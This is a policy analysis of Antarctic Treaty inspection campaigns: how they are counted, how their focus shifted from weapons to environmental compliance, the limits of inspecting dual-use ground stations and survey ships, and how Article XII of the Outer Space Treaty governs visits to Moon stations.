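Antarctic Treaty states have carried out at least 62 inspection campaigns since 1963, and no public report appears to record a military violation. A campaign is one tour by one or more states and may cover a single station or two dozen places. Published inspection totals range from about 50 to nearly 400, mainly because some authors count tours and others count places visited.

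### Counting tours and counting places

The treaty secretariat's database listed 60 inspections between 1961 and February 2020, according to CSIS. Other counts fit that figure. The Republic of Korea's *Rethinking Antarctic Treaty inspections* (2016) used the same records and found 52 up to the end of the 2014–15 season. In *Participación argentina en inspecciones antárticas* (2023), Conde Garrido, an Argentine diplomat who has worked on Antarctic policy, counted 34 up to 2000 and 26 after that.

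*The utility of inspections* (Harding, Strachan and Innes, 2016), a postgraduate paper at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, gives a much larger number, 386 inspections since 1962. This total almost certainly counts each place separately, since the paper treats stations, vessels, protected areas and refuges as sites open to inspection. One tour can add many inspections to such a total. The UK Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Antarctic Treaty Inspections Programme Report 2012* (2013) covers a two-week trip by Britain, the Netherlands and Spain to 12 permanent bases, three unoccupied ones, three historic sites, four cruise ships, a yacht and a wreck. If 52 campaigns produced 386 site inspections, the average was about seven each, which is plausible. The Lowy Institute also counts sites. Its 11 inspections in 2019–20 came from two campaigns, in which Australia inspected six sites and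 the United States five.

Two more campaigns bring the total from 60 to at least 62. The Australian Antarctic Division reports that Australian observers inspected the French station Dumont d'Urville, the French and Italian station Robert Guillard, and the French supply ship L'Astrolabe in December 2023. The United States inspected four countries' stations in January 2026. Conde Garrido still counted 60 campaigns in late 2023, so nobody seems to have inspected anything for almost four years after February 2020. The pandemic, which disrupted all Antarctic operations, is the obvious explanation.

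Published counts of American inspection campaigns disagree. The U.S. State Department's report on a November 2006 tour called it the twelfth American inspection. The department's 2020 announcement, reprinted by HSToday, called that year's inspection the fifteenth, and *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) called the January 2026 inspection the sixteenth. But two years earlier, Muntean had put the total at 17 in a piece for CSIS.

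Two small inspections would explain the gap, since adding them to the official 15 gives 17. A list in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's 2017 report, based on the secretariat's database, includes an American inspection in 2005, but the State Department's 2006 report dates the previous inspection to 2001. CSIS also counts two American inspections since 2013, only one of which included national security officials, while the department described the 2020 inspection as the first since 2012. The department probably leaves out minor visits that the database includes. The 2005 inspection may have been of a protected area, because CSIS says the United States inspected one that year.

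### The first visits

New Zealand carried out the first inspection, in 1963, at two American stations, McMurdo and the South Pole. In 1964 the United States inspected several countries' stations, including two Soviet ones. The earlier inspection of American stations by an ally must have made it easier to present the visit to the Soviet stations as routine.

Planners in Washington worried that an inspection might damage the cooperation the treaty was meant to protect, so Dean Rusk reminded the team that its hosts were friendly. The United States also published its inspectors' findings instead of classifying them.

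Phleger, the chief US negotiator, also hoped Antarctica would make it easier to reach agreements with the Soviet Union on nuclear testing, surprise attack and general disarmament. If inspectors could visit Soviet stations without a quarrel, the Soviet government might stop seeing inspection as a hostile act. The visits did go smoothly, but the Soviet government continued to refuse inspections on its own territory for another two decades.

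Other governments valued the right for more local reasons. In April 1961, two months before the treaty came into force, the Argentine deputy Juan Carlos Manes pointed out that until then anybody could enter Antarctica and set up bases freely. The treaty, he said, would let observers enter those bases and denounce any country that was breaking the rules. Argentina had a claim to defend and neighbours it did not trust, so Manes was concerned about more countries than the two superpowers.

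### Who inspects, and who doesn't

The United States carried out eight of the 13 Antarctic inspections before 1985. Twelve countries took part in inspections in the first three decades and 22 in the next three. By 2015, 23 of the 29 Consultative Parties had joined at least one, although the Republic of Korea found that a few states, mostly original signatories, had carried out far more inspections than the rest.

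| Country | Inspection campaigns | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 16 by January 2026 in the official count; CSIS gives 17 by 2024 | First in 1964 |
| **Australia** | 12 by December 2023 | Only one in the treaty's first 20 years |
| **United Kingdom** | 8 by 2024 | 138 sites, more than any other country; seven of the eight were joint |
| **Russia** | 2 by 2024 | Both in 2012, with the United States |
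| **China** | 2 by 2024 | 1990 and 2015 |

Joint campaigns explain much of the wider participation. The first was in 1988–89, when New Zealand and the United States inspected 11 stations together. By Conde Garrido's count, five of the 34 campaigns up to 2000 were joint, as were 11 of the next 26. Some of the newer inspecting countries therefore joined tours that better-equipped governments had organised, and might not have gone on their own.

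States with a territorial claim tend to inspect inside it, because their ships and aircraft already operate there and they want to know what foreigners are doing in an area they regard as their own. Britain had gone outside its claim on only two of its eight campaigns, and Argentina and Chile had never gone outside theirs. Australia is the main exception. Its observers have gone to the Ross Sea and the Antarctic Peninsula, and in December 2016 they inspected the American station at the South Pole.

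The countries that Western governments most want to inspect have made few Antarctic inspections themselves. The Soviet Union apparently never made one. CSIS suggests that the Soviet government's general opposition to inspection held it back, even though it wanted to know what its rivals were doing. Because it called inspection espionage elsewhere, it would have found it awkward to send its own inspectors. China became a Consultative Party in 1985 and made its first inspection in 1990, but didn't make its second until 2015.

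### Americans and Russians on the same aircraft

Russia's two inspections came during the "reset", a brief attempt to improve relations with Washington. The U.S. State Department (2012) announced the first on 21 January 2012 and described it as the first joint inspection by either country, although the United States had carried out one with New Zealand in 1988–89. According to TASS, the Russian news agency, the team worked from McMurdo between 23 and 28 January. It visited Italy's Mario Zucchelli station, the French-Italian Concordia station and New Zealand's Scott Base. The Russian foreign ministry reported that all three were complying with the treaty.

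In September the American secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, signed a memorandum on cooperation in Antarctica. Rediff (2012), an Indian news site, reported that the memorandum helped make a second tour possible. The tour lasted ten days and ended on 8 December. The U.S. State Department's *United States and Russian Federation Conclude Joint Inspection in Antarctica* (2012) lists six stations: Bharati and Maitri (India), Princess Elisabeth (Belgium), Syowa (Japan), Troll (Norway) and Zhongshan (China).

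All nine stations on the two tours belonged to other countries. The Americans and Russians did not inspect each other's stations, even though the January team was staying at McMurdo, an American station. The tours showed that officials from the two governments could plan an inspection together and agree on what they had seen, but they did not check whether either government was itself complying with the treaty. Muntean has since proposed a joint American and Chinese inspection on the same model, as a discreet way for the two countries to show that they can work together.

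### The stations inspectors miss

Which stations get inspected depends a lot on geography. The Republic of Korea found that inspectors went most often to the Antarctic Peninsula, the part of the continent nearest to South America. Dronning Maud Land came second because it has good air links. King George Island, off the Peninsula, is a typical easy choice because its many stations are close together. Repeat visits there and elsewhere produced much the same information and few new recommendations.

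The same thing happens in the Ross Sea. American inspectors went to Mario Zucchelli in January 2012 and again in February 2020. The Chinese site on Inexpressible Island had its first inspection on 5 January 2020 and its second within about five weeks, because the Australians and the Americans both happened to choose it that summer.

Meanwhile, the 2017 Consultative Meeting report listed at least 30 facilities that nobody had inspected since 1998, the year the treaty's environmental protocol came into force. Many were small summer camps, and the United States pointed out that some had been out of use for years. But the list also included five stations that were open all year:

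- Belgrano II (Argentina), last inspected in 1982
- Dumont d'Urville (France), last inspected in 1994
- Mirny (Russia), last inspected in 1994
- Orcadas (Argentina), last inspected in 1994
- Progress (Russia), never inspected since it opened in 1989

China's Kunlun station, which opened in 2009 at Dome A, high on the inland ice, had never had an inspection either.

Not every government thought the gaps were equally important. France argued that an absence of past inspections should not be the only or the main reason to choose a station. Australia wanted to spend scarce resources on large facilities, especially those that could do the most environmental harm. Australia's approach makes sense for finding leaking fuel tanks, but it is less reassuring about weapons, because a government that wanted to hide them might prefer a small, rarely visited site.

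Australia has done more than most countries to inspect sites that had gone uninspected for years or had never been inspected. In 2010 its observers made the first inspection of Soyuz, an empty Russian camp. In 2011 they went to Vostok, Russia's station deep in the interior, which nobody had inspected since at least 1998. Four of their six inspections in 2020 were of sites that had never been inspected before. Their 2023 inspection of Dumont d'Urville was the first there in almost three decades.

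Even a well-equipped team can miss places it planned to see. In 2006 a US team had an ice-strengthened research ship and almost three weeks. They inspected six stations and three tourist ships, but heavy ice kept them from reaching Argentina's San Martín station, and a Spanish station had not yet opened for the summer. They reported seeing "only a small proportion" of the stations and tourist vessels in Antarctica.

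### The Larsemann Hills, January 2026

In January 2026 American inspectors went to the Larsemann Hills, an ice-free stretch of coast in East Antarctica where Australia, China, India and Russia have stations close together. The State Department announced on 22 January that they had finished. Muntean called it a surprise inspection meant to answer questions about possible threats to American security. He had also called the 2020 inspection a surprise, so the word does not necessarily mean that the stations had no advance notice.

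The choice of place filled an obvious gap, because as of 2017 nobody had inspected Russia's Progress station or Australia's Law base in the hills. The joint American and Russian team of December 2012 had inspected the Chinese and Indian stations there, but not Progress.

The United States presented its report to the Consultative Meeting in Hiroshima in May. According to the communiqué from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the parties "welcomed" the report. The communiqué names the four countries whose stations the team visited but gives no findings. The report probably contained no accusation of a military violation, because the meeting works by consensus and China and Russia, which both attended, would have been unlikely to welcome a report that accused them of breaking the treaty. This inference rests only on the communiqué's statement that the parties welcomed the report.

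In 2024 Muntean urged the United States to inspect every three to five years and complained that it had carried out only one full inspection in a decade. This inspection came six years after the previous one. But the Trump administration did use its right to inspect, at Chinese and Russian stations and at those of two friendly countries, when some observers expected it to change course in Antarctica. The practice of including an ally's station dates back to the 1960s, and it makes an inspection look less like an accusation.

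### Has any inspection found a military violation?

No Antarctic inspection appears to have found a military violation of the treaty. Neither CSIS's review of the inspection record nor the Republic of Korea's mentions one, and the reports on individual campaigns are consistent with this. The American team of 2006 found "no arms violations" and no activities with military implications at the six stations it inspected. The joint teams of 2012 reported compliance at the stations they visited in January. The American inspection of 2020 also found no violations, and the Australian Antarctic Division reported that everything its own team observed that year complied with the treaty, including its rules on peaceful use and non-militarisation.

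Inspectors have criticised many other things, such as rusting fuel drums, waste oil and missing paperwork, so they are willing to report faults, at least in environmental and administrative matters.

### What a clean record can prove

A report of no violations is evidence of compliance only to the extent that the inspectors would have noticed a violation, and to notice one they first have to visit the right station. Suppose there is a hidden violation at one of Antarctica's 76 stations, and each campaign inspects six stations chosen at random. A single campaign has about an 8 percent chance of reaching that station, and ten campaigns have about a 56 percent chance of reaching it at least once. If inspectors who get there recognise the violation only half the time, ten campaigns have about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

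Inspectors do not choose stations at random, which can raise or lower the odds of finding a violation. Satellite images and intelligence can point them to a suspicious site. But a team that repeatedly visits King George Island because it is convenient learns nothing about Kunlun. A government planning to cheat can also look up which stations inspectors never reach.

The size of a violation also affects how likely inspectors are to find it. Inspectors from more than 20 countries have made several hundred site visits, so it is very unlikely that any frequently inspected station was a military base. The visits provide much less evidence about dual-use instruments.

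American inspectors in 2006 reported "universal cooperation" from the stations they inspected, and both teams in 2020 had full access. This cooperation is an achievement, but it means that inspectors have had little practice dealing with refusals. The treaty requires stations to admit inspectors, but inspectors cannot force their way in, so a refusal would leave them with a diplomatic dispute instead of a finding. The refusal would also be revealing, since so many other stations have let inspectors in.

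Inspectors may also hold back because they often depend on other countries for flights and lodging. Rusk's instructions of 1964 show how much a government can value friendly relations. The inspecting state gives the host its report for comment before sending it to everyone else, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *Travel 10 000km across Antarctica by podcast* describes Australia doing after its 2020 tour. This helps correct mistakes, but it also lets the host press for a doubtful observation to be removed. No known case suggests that a host has had a military observation removed this way.

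The hardest thing to allow for is whether any state wanted to militarise Antarctica. The continent is far from the targets a missile force would need to reach, supplying a base there is slow and expensive, and the superpowers had better places to put their weapons. If nobody wanted to militarise it, the inspectors would have found nothing however thorough they were.

Muntean argues that inspections deter states that might otherwise cheat. He may be right, but a clean record cannot prove it, because inspectors would also find no violations if states had no interest in cheating. Better evidence would be a case in which a government dropped a military plan in Antarctica because it expected inspectors to discover it, but no such case has come to light.

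The record of Antarctic inspections is better evidence that governments will admit inspectors than that inspectors can detect violations. The Soviet Union let American officials into two of its stations in 1964, and governments on bad terms with one another have kept opening their buildings in Antarctica since then. As far as anyone knows, though, none of them had a weapon to hide when the inspectors arrived.

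## How did Antarctic inspections shift from weapons to the environment?

Around 1990, Antarctic inspectors turned most of their attention from weapons to pollution, waste and safety. The 1991 Environmental Protocol then made environmental protection a formal purpose of inspection. Inspectors can still search for weapons and still ask about them, but a typical report now covers arms in a sentence or two and discusses fuel tanks at length.

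### From missiles to waste oil

In the 1950s the main worry was that the United States or the Soviet Union would put ballistic missiles at its Antarctic stations, according to *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in *Antarctic Science*. For the first few decades, inspectors concentrated on demilitarisation. By the 1980s governments were arguing about minerals. The United States, the Soviet Union and 17 other states signed a convention on Antarctic mining in 1988, according to Walters in *US Senate chair*, an article for the South African news site Daily Maverick. Governments then abandoned the convention and in 1991 signed the Environmental Protocol, which bans mining.

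The change was already obvious in early 1993, when British, Italian and South Korean observers toured 16 stations and three tourist ships around the Antarctic Peninsula. *Report of a Joint Inspection under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty* (Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, 1994) states that they focused on environmental issues. Its section on arms at South Korea's King Sejong station is one sentence, recording that the station held no firearms or explosives. The team wrote much more about the station's incinerator, sewage and fuel tanks, and about a cracked pipe that had leaked some 15 tonnes of diesel in 1991. At the British station Faraday, they found one rifle, for putting down injured animals, and noted that the base commander kept the bolt and ammunition locked up.

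The team had military knowledge, since two of its five observers were Royal Navy officers and it travelled on a Royal Navy ship. It wrote little about arms because it found almost none and had come mainly to look at other things.

By 2005, the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections* described inspections as being as much about environmental protection as peaceful science. Two of the six members of the 2006 American team were officials from the Environmental Protection Agency. In its general conclusions, the US State Department wrote two sentences about arms and military activity, then several paragraphs about waste oil, scrap metal, environmental paperwork and unreliable radio contact. The same team also inspected tourist ships, which no American team had done before.

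### What Article 14 added

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty gives states a right to inspect. Article 14 of the Environmental Protocol requires inspections, which the Consultative Parties "shall arrange", "individually or collectively" (text reproduced in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *Article 14*). But it doesn't specify how often inspections must happen or which state must carry them out, so it would be hard to show that any one state had broken this duty.

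Inspections under the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* follow the rules of Article VII of the Treaty, with the same freedom of access, so one team can check compliance with both agreements in a single visit. The Protocol also lets observers see the records it requires stations to keep, such as waste records. Neither agreement expressly requires a station to log the satellites its antennas contact, or to show such a log to observers.

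Article 14 also requires the inspecting state to send its report to the states whose stations or ships it covers. Those states may comment on the report but have no right to change it or block its publication. The report and comments then go to all parties and to the Protocol's environmental committee, and they become public after the next Consultative Meeting has considered them.

The Protocol did not come into force until January 1998, but governments had promised in 1991 to apply it as far as they could in the meantime, and the 1993 team was acting on that promise.

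### What the checklists ask

The 1993 team used its own checklists, which Britain presented to the Consultative Meeting in 1994. In 1995 the Meeting adopted four official checklists, for working stations, ships, abandoned stations and waste dumps. *Inspections under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty* reproduces them. Checklist A, for working stations, has 111 items under 21 headings, and only five of the items deal directly with weapons or the military.

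| Subject in Checklist A (1995) | Numbered items |
|---|---|
| Waste management | 15 |
| Buildings, runways and other physical features | 11 |
| Fuel storage and use | 9 |
| Firearms and explosives | 3 |
| Military support and equipment | 2 |
| Communications | 1 |

Some of the other items could still help an inspector looking for military activity. Checklist A covers how many people a station can house, how much power its generators can produce, how much fuel they burn in a year and how many flights it handles. If a station used far more power than its declared research needed, its operators would have to explain why. The single item on communications is much less useful, because it does not cover whom the station communicates with.

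Under the 1995 resolution, the checklists are "not mandatory" and inspectors should not treat them as a questionnaire. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting adopted a revised station checklist in 2010, which is also optional. In the Meeting's 2017 discussions, several governments repeated that the lists must not limit what inspectors look at. Press and McGee agree that the lists are advisory but find that they generally shape how inspectors work. A team with half a day at a station will probably start with the printed questions.

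Argentina and France fill in the checklist for their own stations before inspectors arrive, which saves time on site. Norway was wary of relying on these completed checklists because what inspectors find on the spot is more interesting. This caution matters a great deal when inspectors are checking for military equipment, since the host includes only what it is willing to declare. Under the 1995 guidance, inspectors should separate what they saw from what they took from documents, which partly addresses the problem.

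### The review of 2014

In 2014, nine countries, led by Britain, presented a review of ten years of inspections to the Consultative Meeting in Brasília. They drew recurring themes from existing reports rather than making new visits. Inspectors from 15 countries had written those reports after visiting more than 50 stations, some several times, along with 10 ships, 13 historic monuments and eight specially protected areas.

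That sample included most of the main stations, so it was good for finding common faults, though poor for finding anything the inspectors hadn't looked for. According to the editorial *Failing to learn from inspections*, the proposals covered fire alarms, better handling of waste and waste water, and ways for stations to share internet connections, power and water supplies. It mentions none on military equipment.

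The proposals led to a long argument and almost no action. The sponsors expected inspected states to respond to criticism and tell the Meeting what they had fixed. Some governments objected that this would turn advice into an obligation, and that compulsory reporting would infringe their sovereignty. Almost the only point everyone accepted was that the secretariat should archive inspection reports so that people could search them by station. Three years later, the contact group on inspections again recommended a system that would let users click on a station and see its past inspections, so the archive had evidently not met the need.

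The editorial blames a "legalistic approach" for burying sensible advice. Recommending a fire alarm does not seem to threaten any country's sovereignty, but the objectors were right that the recommendations are not binding. In 2017 the United States added that station operators may reasonably disagree with inspectors about how to spend a limited budget.

Norway suggested treating breaches of the treaty differently from advice, and formally reviewing what a state had done about a breach. That would meet much of the objection, because a government cannot easily claim a sovereign right to ignore a rule it has accepted. Norway had already promised to work for more structured follow-up in its white paper *International legal framework*. Yet in 2016 the Republic of Korea found no well-defined system for telling inspectors, hosts and other parties what had happened after an inspection. A host can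 fix the problem, explain why it disagrees or do nothing, and other governments may not find out which until the next inspection.

### Did the change weaken the search for weapons?

There is a good case that environmental work kept inspections going. Inspections are expensive, and governments might have lost interest in paying for them just to confirm again that research stations held no missiles. Checking for environmental problems such as leaking tanks gave them another reason to go. It also made the visits easier to accept, because a host can admit inspectors who have come to look at its waste without seeming to be under suspicion. South Korea observed that Antarctic inspections, unlike many others, do not presume that somebody has broken the rules. The Lowy Institute argues that they reassure states that others are not gaining an advantage by cheating.

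An environmental inspector also has to enter most of the places where a host might hide something bulky, including fuel stores, workshops and generator sheds. Wider participation in inspections after 1990 fits this account but doesn't prove it, because joint tours also made taking part cheaper.

One counterargument is that inspection teams now have the wrong skills for military inspection. South Korea found that teams commonly consist of officials from foreign and environment ministries and staff from research institutes. The skills that governments listed in 2017 did not include military electronics, and most of those governments wanted inspectors to spend more time on tourism. Australia was more doubtful, arguing that inspection was mainly meant to check governments' own activities.

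Governments can fix this by also sending national security officials, as the United States did in 2020. But even American teams do not always include them, according to the inspection record compiled by CSIS.

Environmental visits are a weaker check on dual-use equipment, which serves both civilian and military purposes. Better-qualified inspectors would only partly solve this, because the evidence they need is often not at the station.

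### What can an inspector learn from an antenna?

Satellites in polar orbits pass close to the poles on every trip around the Earth, so a ground station there can contact many of them each day. In *The Road to Space Runs through the Poles*, Pincus and Marsh (2026) point out that the data are useful to both civilians and soldiers. A weather image helps a fishing fleet and a navy, and the same dish can receive data from both research and spy satellites.

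China, Russia and Western countries all have equipment that raises this problem:

- **China:** The new Qinling station has a satellite ground station. Funaiole, in *China Makes Progress on Its Fifth Antarctic Research Station*, warned while it was still at the planning stage that its antennas could serve military and intelligence purposes. The US Defense Department made a similar point in 2024 about Chinese facilities in Antarctica generally. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from a Warsaw research centre, argues that China's Antarctic facilities play an important part in its rivalry with the United States in space.
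- **Russia:** Pincus and Marsh cite reports that the Russian space agency built a ground station at Progress for its programme of observing the Earth from orbit.
- **Norway:** A Norwegian company runs TrollSat in Antarctica and its larger sister station, SvalSat, on the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. Russia accuses Norway of using SvalSat for military purposes in violation of a separate treaty on Svalbard.

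These accusations mostly rest on what the equipment could do. Alan Hemmings, an expert on Antarctic law at the University of Canterbury, told Walters that the evidence of Chinese and Russian military intelligence gathering was "weak", and that some American research had raised the same suspicions decades earlier. He is right that having equipment that could gather military intelligence is not a violation. But weak public evidence does not prove compliance, because a visitor would find it very difficult to collect strong evidence.

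An inspector can measure a station's dish, see where it points and ask an engineer which frequencies it uses. A suitably trained inspector might notice that the receiver does not suit the declared research. But the station may send its data to another continent within minutes, and from there it can go to a university, a defence ministry or both.

*Tilsyn med satellittjordstasjoner på Svalbard og i Antarktis* (2025), from Norway's communications regulator, Nkom, describes how the agency checks satellite ground stations in Svalbard and Antarctica. Norwegian rules forbid the stations to communicate with satellites that perform specifically military functions, or with any satellite if the data will go only to military users or the purpose is essentially military. The operator needs a permit for each satellite and must log every contact.

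The operator sends the regulator its antenna logs every day. Software compares them with published orbital data to check whether the named satellite was above the horizon and whether the antenna was pointing at it. In June 2025 Nkom used this method to check three months of TrollSat's contacts without going to Antarctica, and it found no irregularities. At SvalSat it found that the station had contacted one satellite after its permit had expired and another that had no permit. The clean result at TrollSat is more credible because the regulator caught a Norwegian company in these small breaches.

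The method relies on logs from the operator, which could leave out a contact. The logs identify the satellite but not everyone who later uses its data, and the rules allow data that have both civilian and military users. Nkom is also a Norwegian regulator checking a Norwegian company, so a foreign government has to trust its work.

Still, Nkom has used the same method on a rival's equipment. A Russian research institute in Barentsburg, a Russian settlement on Svalbard, sends its antenna logs to Nkom daily. Norwegian officials visited in April 2025 and found nothing irregular. The institute complies because Svalbard belongs to Norway and Norwegian regulations apply there. No government has comparable authority over all stations in Antarctica, so the parties would have to agree to exchange their logs.

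Telescopes raise a similar difficulty, because one that follows faint moving objects for astronomers may also be able to track satellites. An inspector can examine a telescope's size and mounting, but would need its observing records to know what it has been following. Muntean wants the United States to review earlier inspection reports for information on telescopes and satellite equipment, including ground equipment for the American GPS system and its Chinese, Russian and European counterparts. He also suggests adding questions to the parties' information exchange if the current ones reveal too little. But governments already rarely report their military equipment, so new questions might go unanswered too.

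Antarctic ground stations may also be less valuable than the accusations imply. A Lowy Institute commentary notes that Antarctica has no undersea cable, so TrollSat has to send its data out by satellite and handles only a fraction of the data that SvalSat does. Satellites also increasingly pass data directly to one another. According to another Lowy Institute article, China's BeiDou navigation system depends less on Antarctica now that it has more ground stations in Africa and South America. Pincus and Marsh reply that polar stations will remain critical until links between satellites are in wide use. If the sceptics are right, the gap in inspection matters less, because a state would gain less by exploiting it.

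### Seismic surveys at sea

The Environmental Protocol bans "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". A ship that maps the rock beneath the seabed with sound waves could be prospecting for minerals or doing research, and may use the same equipment for both. Walters reports that Russia's state mineral explorer, Rosgeo, has led surveys in Antarctica and the surrounding ocean since the ban came into force in 1998, using Cape Town as a staging port. Russia claims to have identified 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas off East Antarctica. Rosgeo told Daily Maverick in 2021 that its work was legal science, and South Africa officially holds that the work meets scientific standards.

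In February 2026 Jim Risch, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, accused Russia of violating the Antarctic Treaty through commercial exploration. Russia does not appear to have drilled, so Hemmings calls the work prospecting, the search for promising areas, and says it violates the Protocol rather than the treaty. Rosgeo's estimates of oil and gas make a purely scientific purpose harder to believe, though a geologist could produce such estimates from data collected for research.

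Inspectors can do little about a survey ship. Under the 1995 checklist for vessels, they may inspect a ship only if it flies the flag of a treaty party and is loading or unloading cargo or people in Antarctica. Anywhere else they need the master's consent, which teams obtained before boarding tourist ships in 1993 and 2006. A survey ship can leave Cape Town, work for weeks on the open sea and return without stopping where inspectors have the right to board it. An aircraft could photograph the cables it was towing, but the photographs would only confirm that the surveys take place, which nobody disputes.

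Governments have been slow to use the other means they have. In 2023 the United States led an effort to reaffirm the mining ban, which Russia joined. In 2024 the United States sanctioned Rosgeo's survey ship, the Akademik Alexander Karpinsky. But Walters found that, as of February 2026, no state had formally raised the surveys at a Consultative Meeting. A state could start by asking Russia for the data. Article III of the Antarctic Treaty requires parties to share scientific results as far as practicable, so if the surveys are science, Russia should be willing to publish the results.

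## What does the right to visit a Moon station allow?

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets any party visit another party's installations on the Moon after giving notice. The host can probably postpone a visit for safety reasons, but it cannot refuse one unless the visiting state has itself refused access. No state has ever made such a visit, so this interpretation rests on the article's two sentences and on the records of the 1966 negotiations.

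### What the article covers

Article XII opens "stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles" on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visits. The treaty doesn't define these terms, but together they seem to cover anything people put on the surface, from a habitat or a mining plant to a parked rover. A company's base should be open too, because the article makes no exception for private property and the treaty holds states responsible for what their companies do in space.

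The United States originally wanted to open "all areas" of celestial bodies as well, as in Antarctica. Dembling and Arons (1967), two NASA lawyers, report in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* that the Soviet delegate thought areas and stations were different kinds of thing. The negotiators put free access to all areas in Article I, which does not require notice. A visitor could therefore argue for a right to drive up to a foreign base and look at it from outside without using Article XII. How close the visitor could go is less clear now that the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for lunar exploration, provide for safety zones.

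The access article does not apply in orbit. It covers a lander once it touches down, but not a crewed station circling the Moon. India suggested including outer space because it expected states to build platforms there, but according to Dembling and Arons, other delegations apparently did not take the idea seriously. One likely reason is that the American draft treaty dealt only with celestial bodies, and the access article kept that scope when the negotiators extended other articles to all of space. Both superpowers also had spy satellites in orbit and would not have wanted a rival to examine them.

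Eisenhower had suggested a different way to check for weapons in orbit. In September 1960 he proposed to the UN General Assembly that the United Nations verify every spacecraft launch. Inspectors could have looked for nuclear weapons before launch, but they would have needed access to American and Soviet launch sites. The 1967 treaty does not require launches to be verified.

Antarctic stations are open "to inspection", but neither the first American draft for the Moon nor Article XII uses that word. The purpose was still to check compliance. Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the United Nations, told delegates that access would assure the world that states were using the Moon only for peaceful purposes. "Open" must at least mean that visitors may go inside. It is less clear whether they may read logs or test equipment. They have no right to take anything away, because the state that owns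 an object on Earth still owns it on the Moon.

The Outer Space Treaty also doesn't define "representatives." The Antarctic Treaty requires observers to be nationals of the state that sends them, and protects them from foreign courts. Article XII does neither, so a country without astronauts could apparently appoint another country's astronaut, which might be its only practical way to visit. But that representative would have no special legal protection in a station under the host's jurisdiction.

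### How the wording changed in 1966

Delegates from 28 countries negotiated the treaty in a UN legal subcommittee, which met in Geneva for just over three weeks in July and August 1966, then in New York for five days that September. The American draft copied the Antarctic rule that stations must be open "at all times", while the Soviet draft had no equivalent article.

The Soviet delegation quickly accepted the principle of open access, but it wanted to delete "at all times", make access conditional on reciprocity and require the two states to agree on the time of each visit. Goldberg objected that dropping "at all times" and requiring agreement on timing would frustrate the right of access, and said that the Antarctic rule had caused no difficulties. The Soviet delegate replied that the amendments were only drafting changes.

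The Soviet Union argued that access should be limited so that visits did not endanger astronauts or interfere with normal operations. This argument persuaded some countries that usually supported the United States. Italy and Japan proposed texts that would protect the crew without requiring the host's consent for every visit. The United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966) reproduces the competing proposals, which differed on who could visit and when.

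| Text | Who may visit | When |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, 21 July** | Parties active on celestial bodies | At all times |
| **Soviet Union, 29 July** | Parties active on celestial bodies, on a basis of reciprocity | At a time both states agree |
| **Italy, 3 August** | All parties | Immediately, if the timing does not endanger the crew or the installation's working |
| **Japan, 4 August** | Parties active on celestial bodies | At all times, taking "maximum precaution" not to interfere |
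| **Article XII** | All parties, on a basis of reciprocity | After "reasonable advance notice" |

On 3 August the Soviet delegate, Platon Morozov, told the subcommittee that he could not accept a right to visit unless the text specified how states would exercise it. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventieth Meeting* (1966), Goldberg objected that prior agreement "implied a sort of veto". The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting* (1966) shows other governments taking sides the next day. Britain warned that requiring a specific agreement for each visit might defeat the whole principle. Mexico pointed out that nobody could know whether such an agreement would take hours or months, and suggested that visitors should instead tell the host when they were coming and what they wanted to see. Mongolia supported the Soviet position, which it thought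 followed from each state's jurisdiction over its own objects in space.

The United States offered a compromise when the talks resumed in New York. It gave up "at all times", accepted the words "on a basis of reciprocity" and required visitors to give notice, so that the two sides could consult and take precautions. But its text, which became Article XII, did not require the host to agree to the visit.

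Accounts differ on how the Soviet delegation received the new text. Dembling and Arons write that the delegates quickly agreed on it. But Goldberg complained at the end of the New York session that the Soviet delegation had seemed unwilling even to discuss it, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-Third Meeting* (1966). Both accounts may be partly right, because the Soviet Union was holding up several articles over a separate demand. It wanted any country that let one state track spacecraft from its territory to give other states the same facilities. Morozov said the United States had tracking agreements with 23 countries. The dispute lasted until shortly before President Johnson announced agreement on the whole treaty on 8 December.

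### Can the host refuse?

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on the treaty in March and April 1967, published as *Treaty on outer space* (1967). Goldberg told the committee that the host could not veto a visit. According to Dembling and Arons, he explained that the United States had accepted the duty to give notice on that understanding.

Goldberg also explained why the United States had not insisted on the Antarctic rule. Astronauts would depend on an uninterrupted supply of oxygen, have to conserve their life-support systems and find it hard to travel over the surface. The United States would not want a Soviet visit to put its astronauts' lives at risk. He added that for the foreseeable future it would be "immensely difficult" to do anything forbidden on the Moon without being detected. If so, the United States gave up little by accepting a weaker right to visit.

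A government's explanation to its own legislature does not bind other governments, but the drafting history supports Goldberg. The Soviet Union asked for a text that required agreement on the time of each visit and did not get it. Article XII provides for consultations, and a state can consult without giving its consent.

Still, Dembling and Arons found general agreement in the negotiations that a host could turn away a visitor who came at a bad time. The host could reasonably postpone the visit, rather than refuse it altogether, until it had repaired an airlock or finished a dangerous experiment. The article also protects "normal operations", so the host could object to a disruptive visit even if it was safe.

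The treaty sets no minimum period of notice and no limit on how often a host may postpone a visit. It also gives no one the authority to decide whether a safety objection is genuine. The host will nearly always know more about its station than the visitor, so it could keep visitors out indefinitely by citing one safety problem after another. Italy wanted strict rules for settling disputes, but the final text has no compulsory procedure. A state that suspected the host of making excuses could protest publicly or close its own stations to the host in return.

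### What does reciprocity require?

Suppose state A has a base on the Moon and state B, which has none, asks to visit it. Whether A must agree depends on what "on a basis of reciprocity" means.

Under the American interpretation, A must let B in. Goldberg argued that a state could refuse another country's visitors only if that country had refused the state's own representatives. B has no base, so it has never turned anyone away. A's obligation would not depend on whether A had ever wanted to inspect anything itself. If B later built a base and shut A out, A could refuse visitors from B in return.

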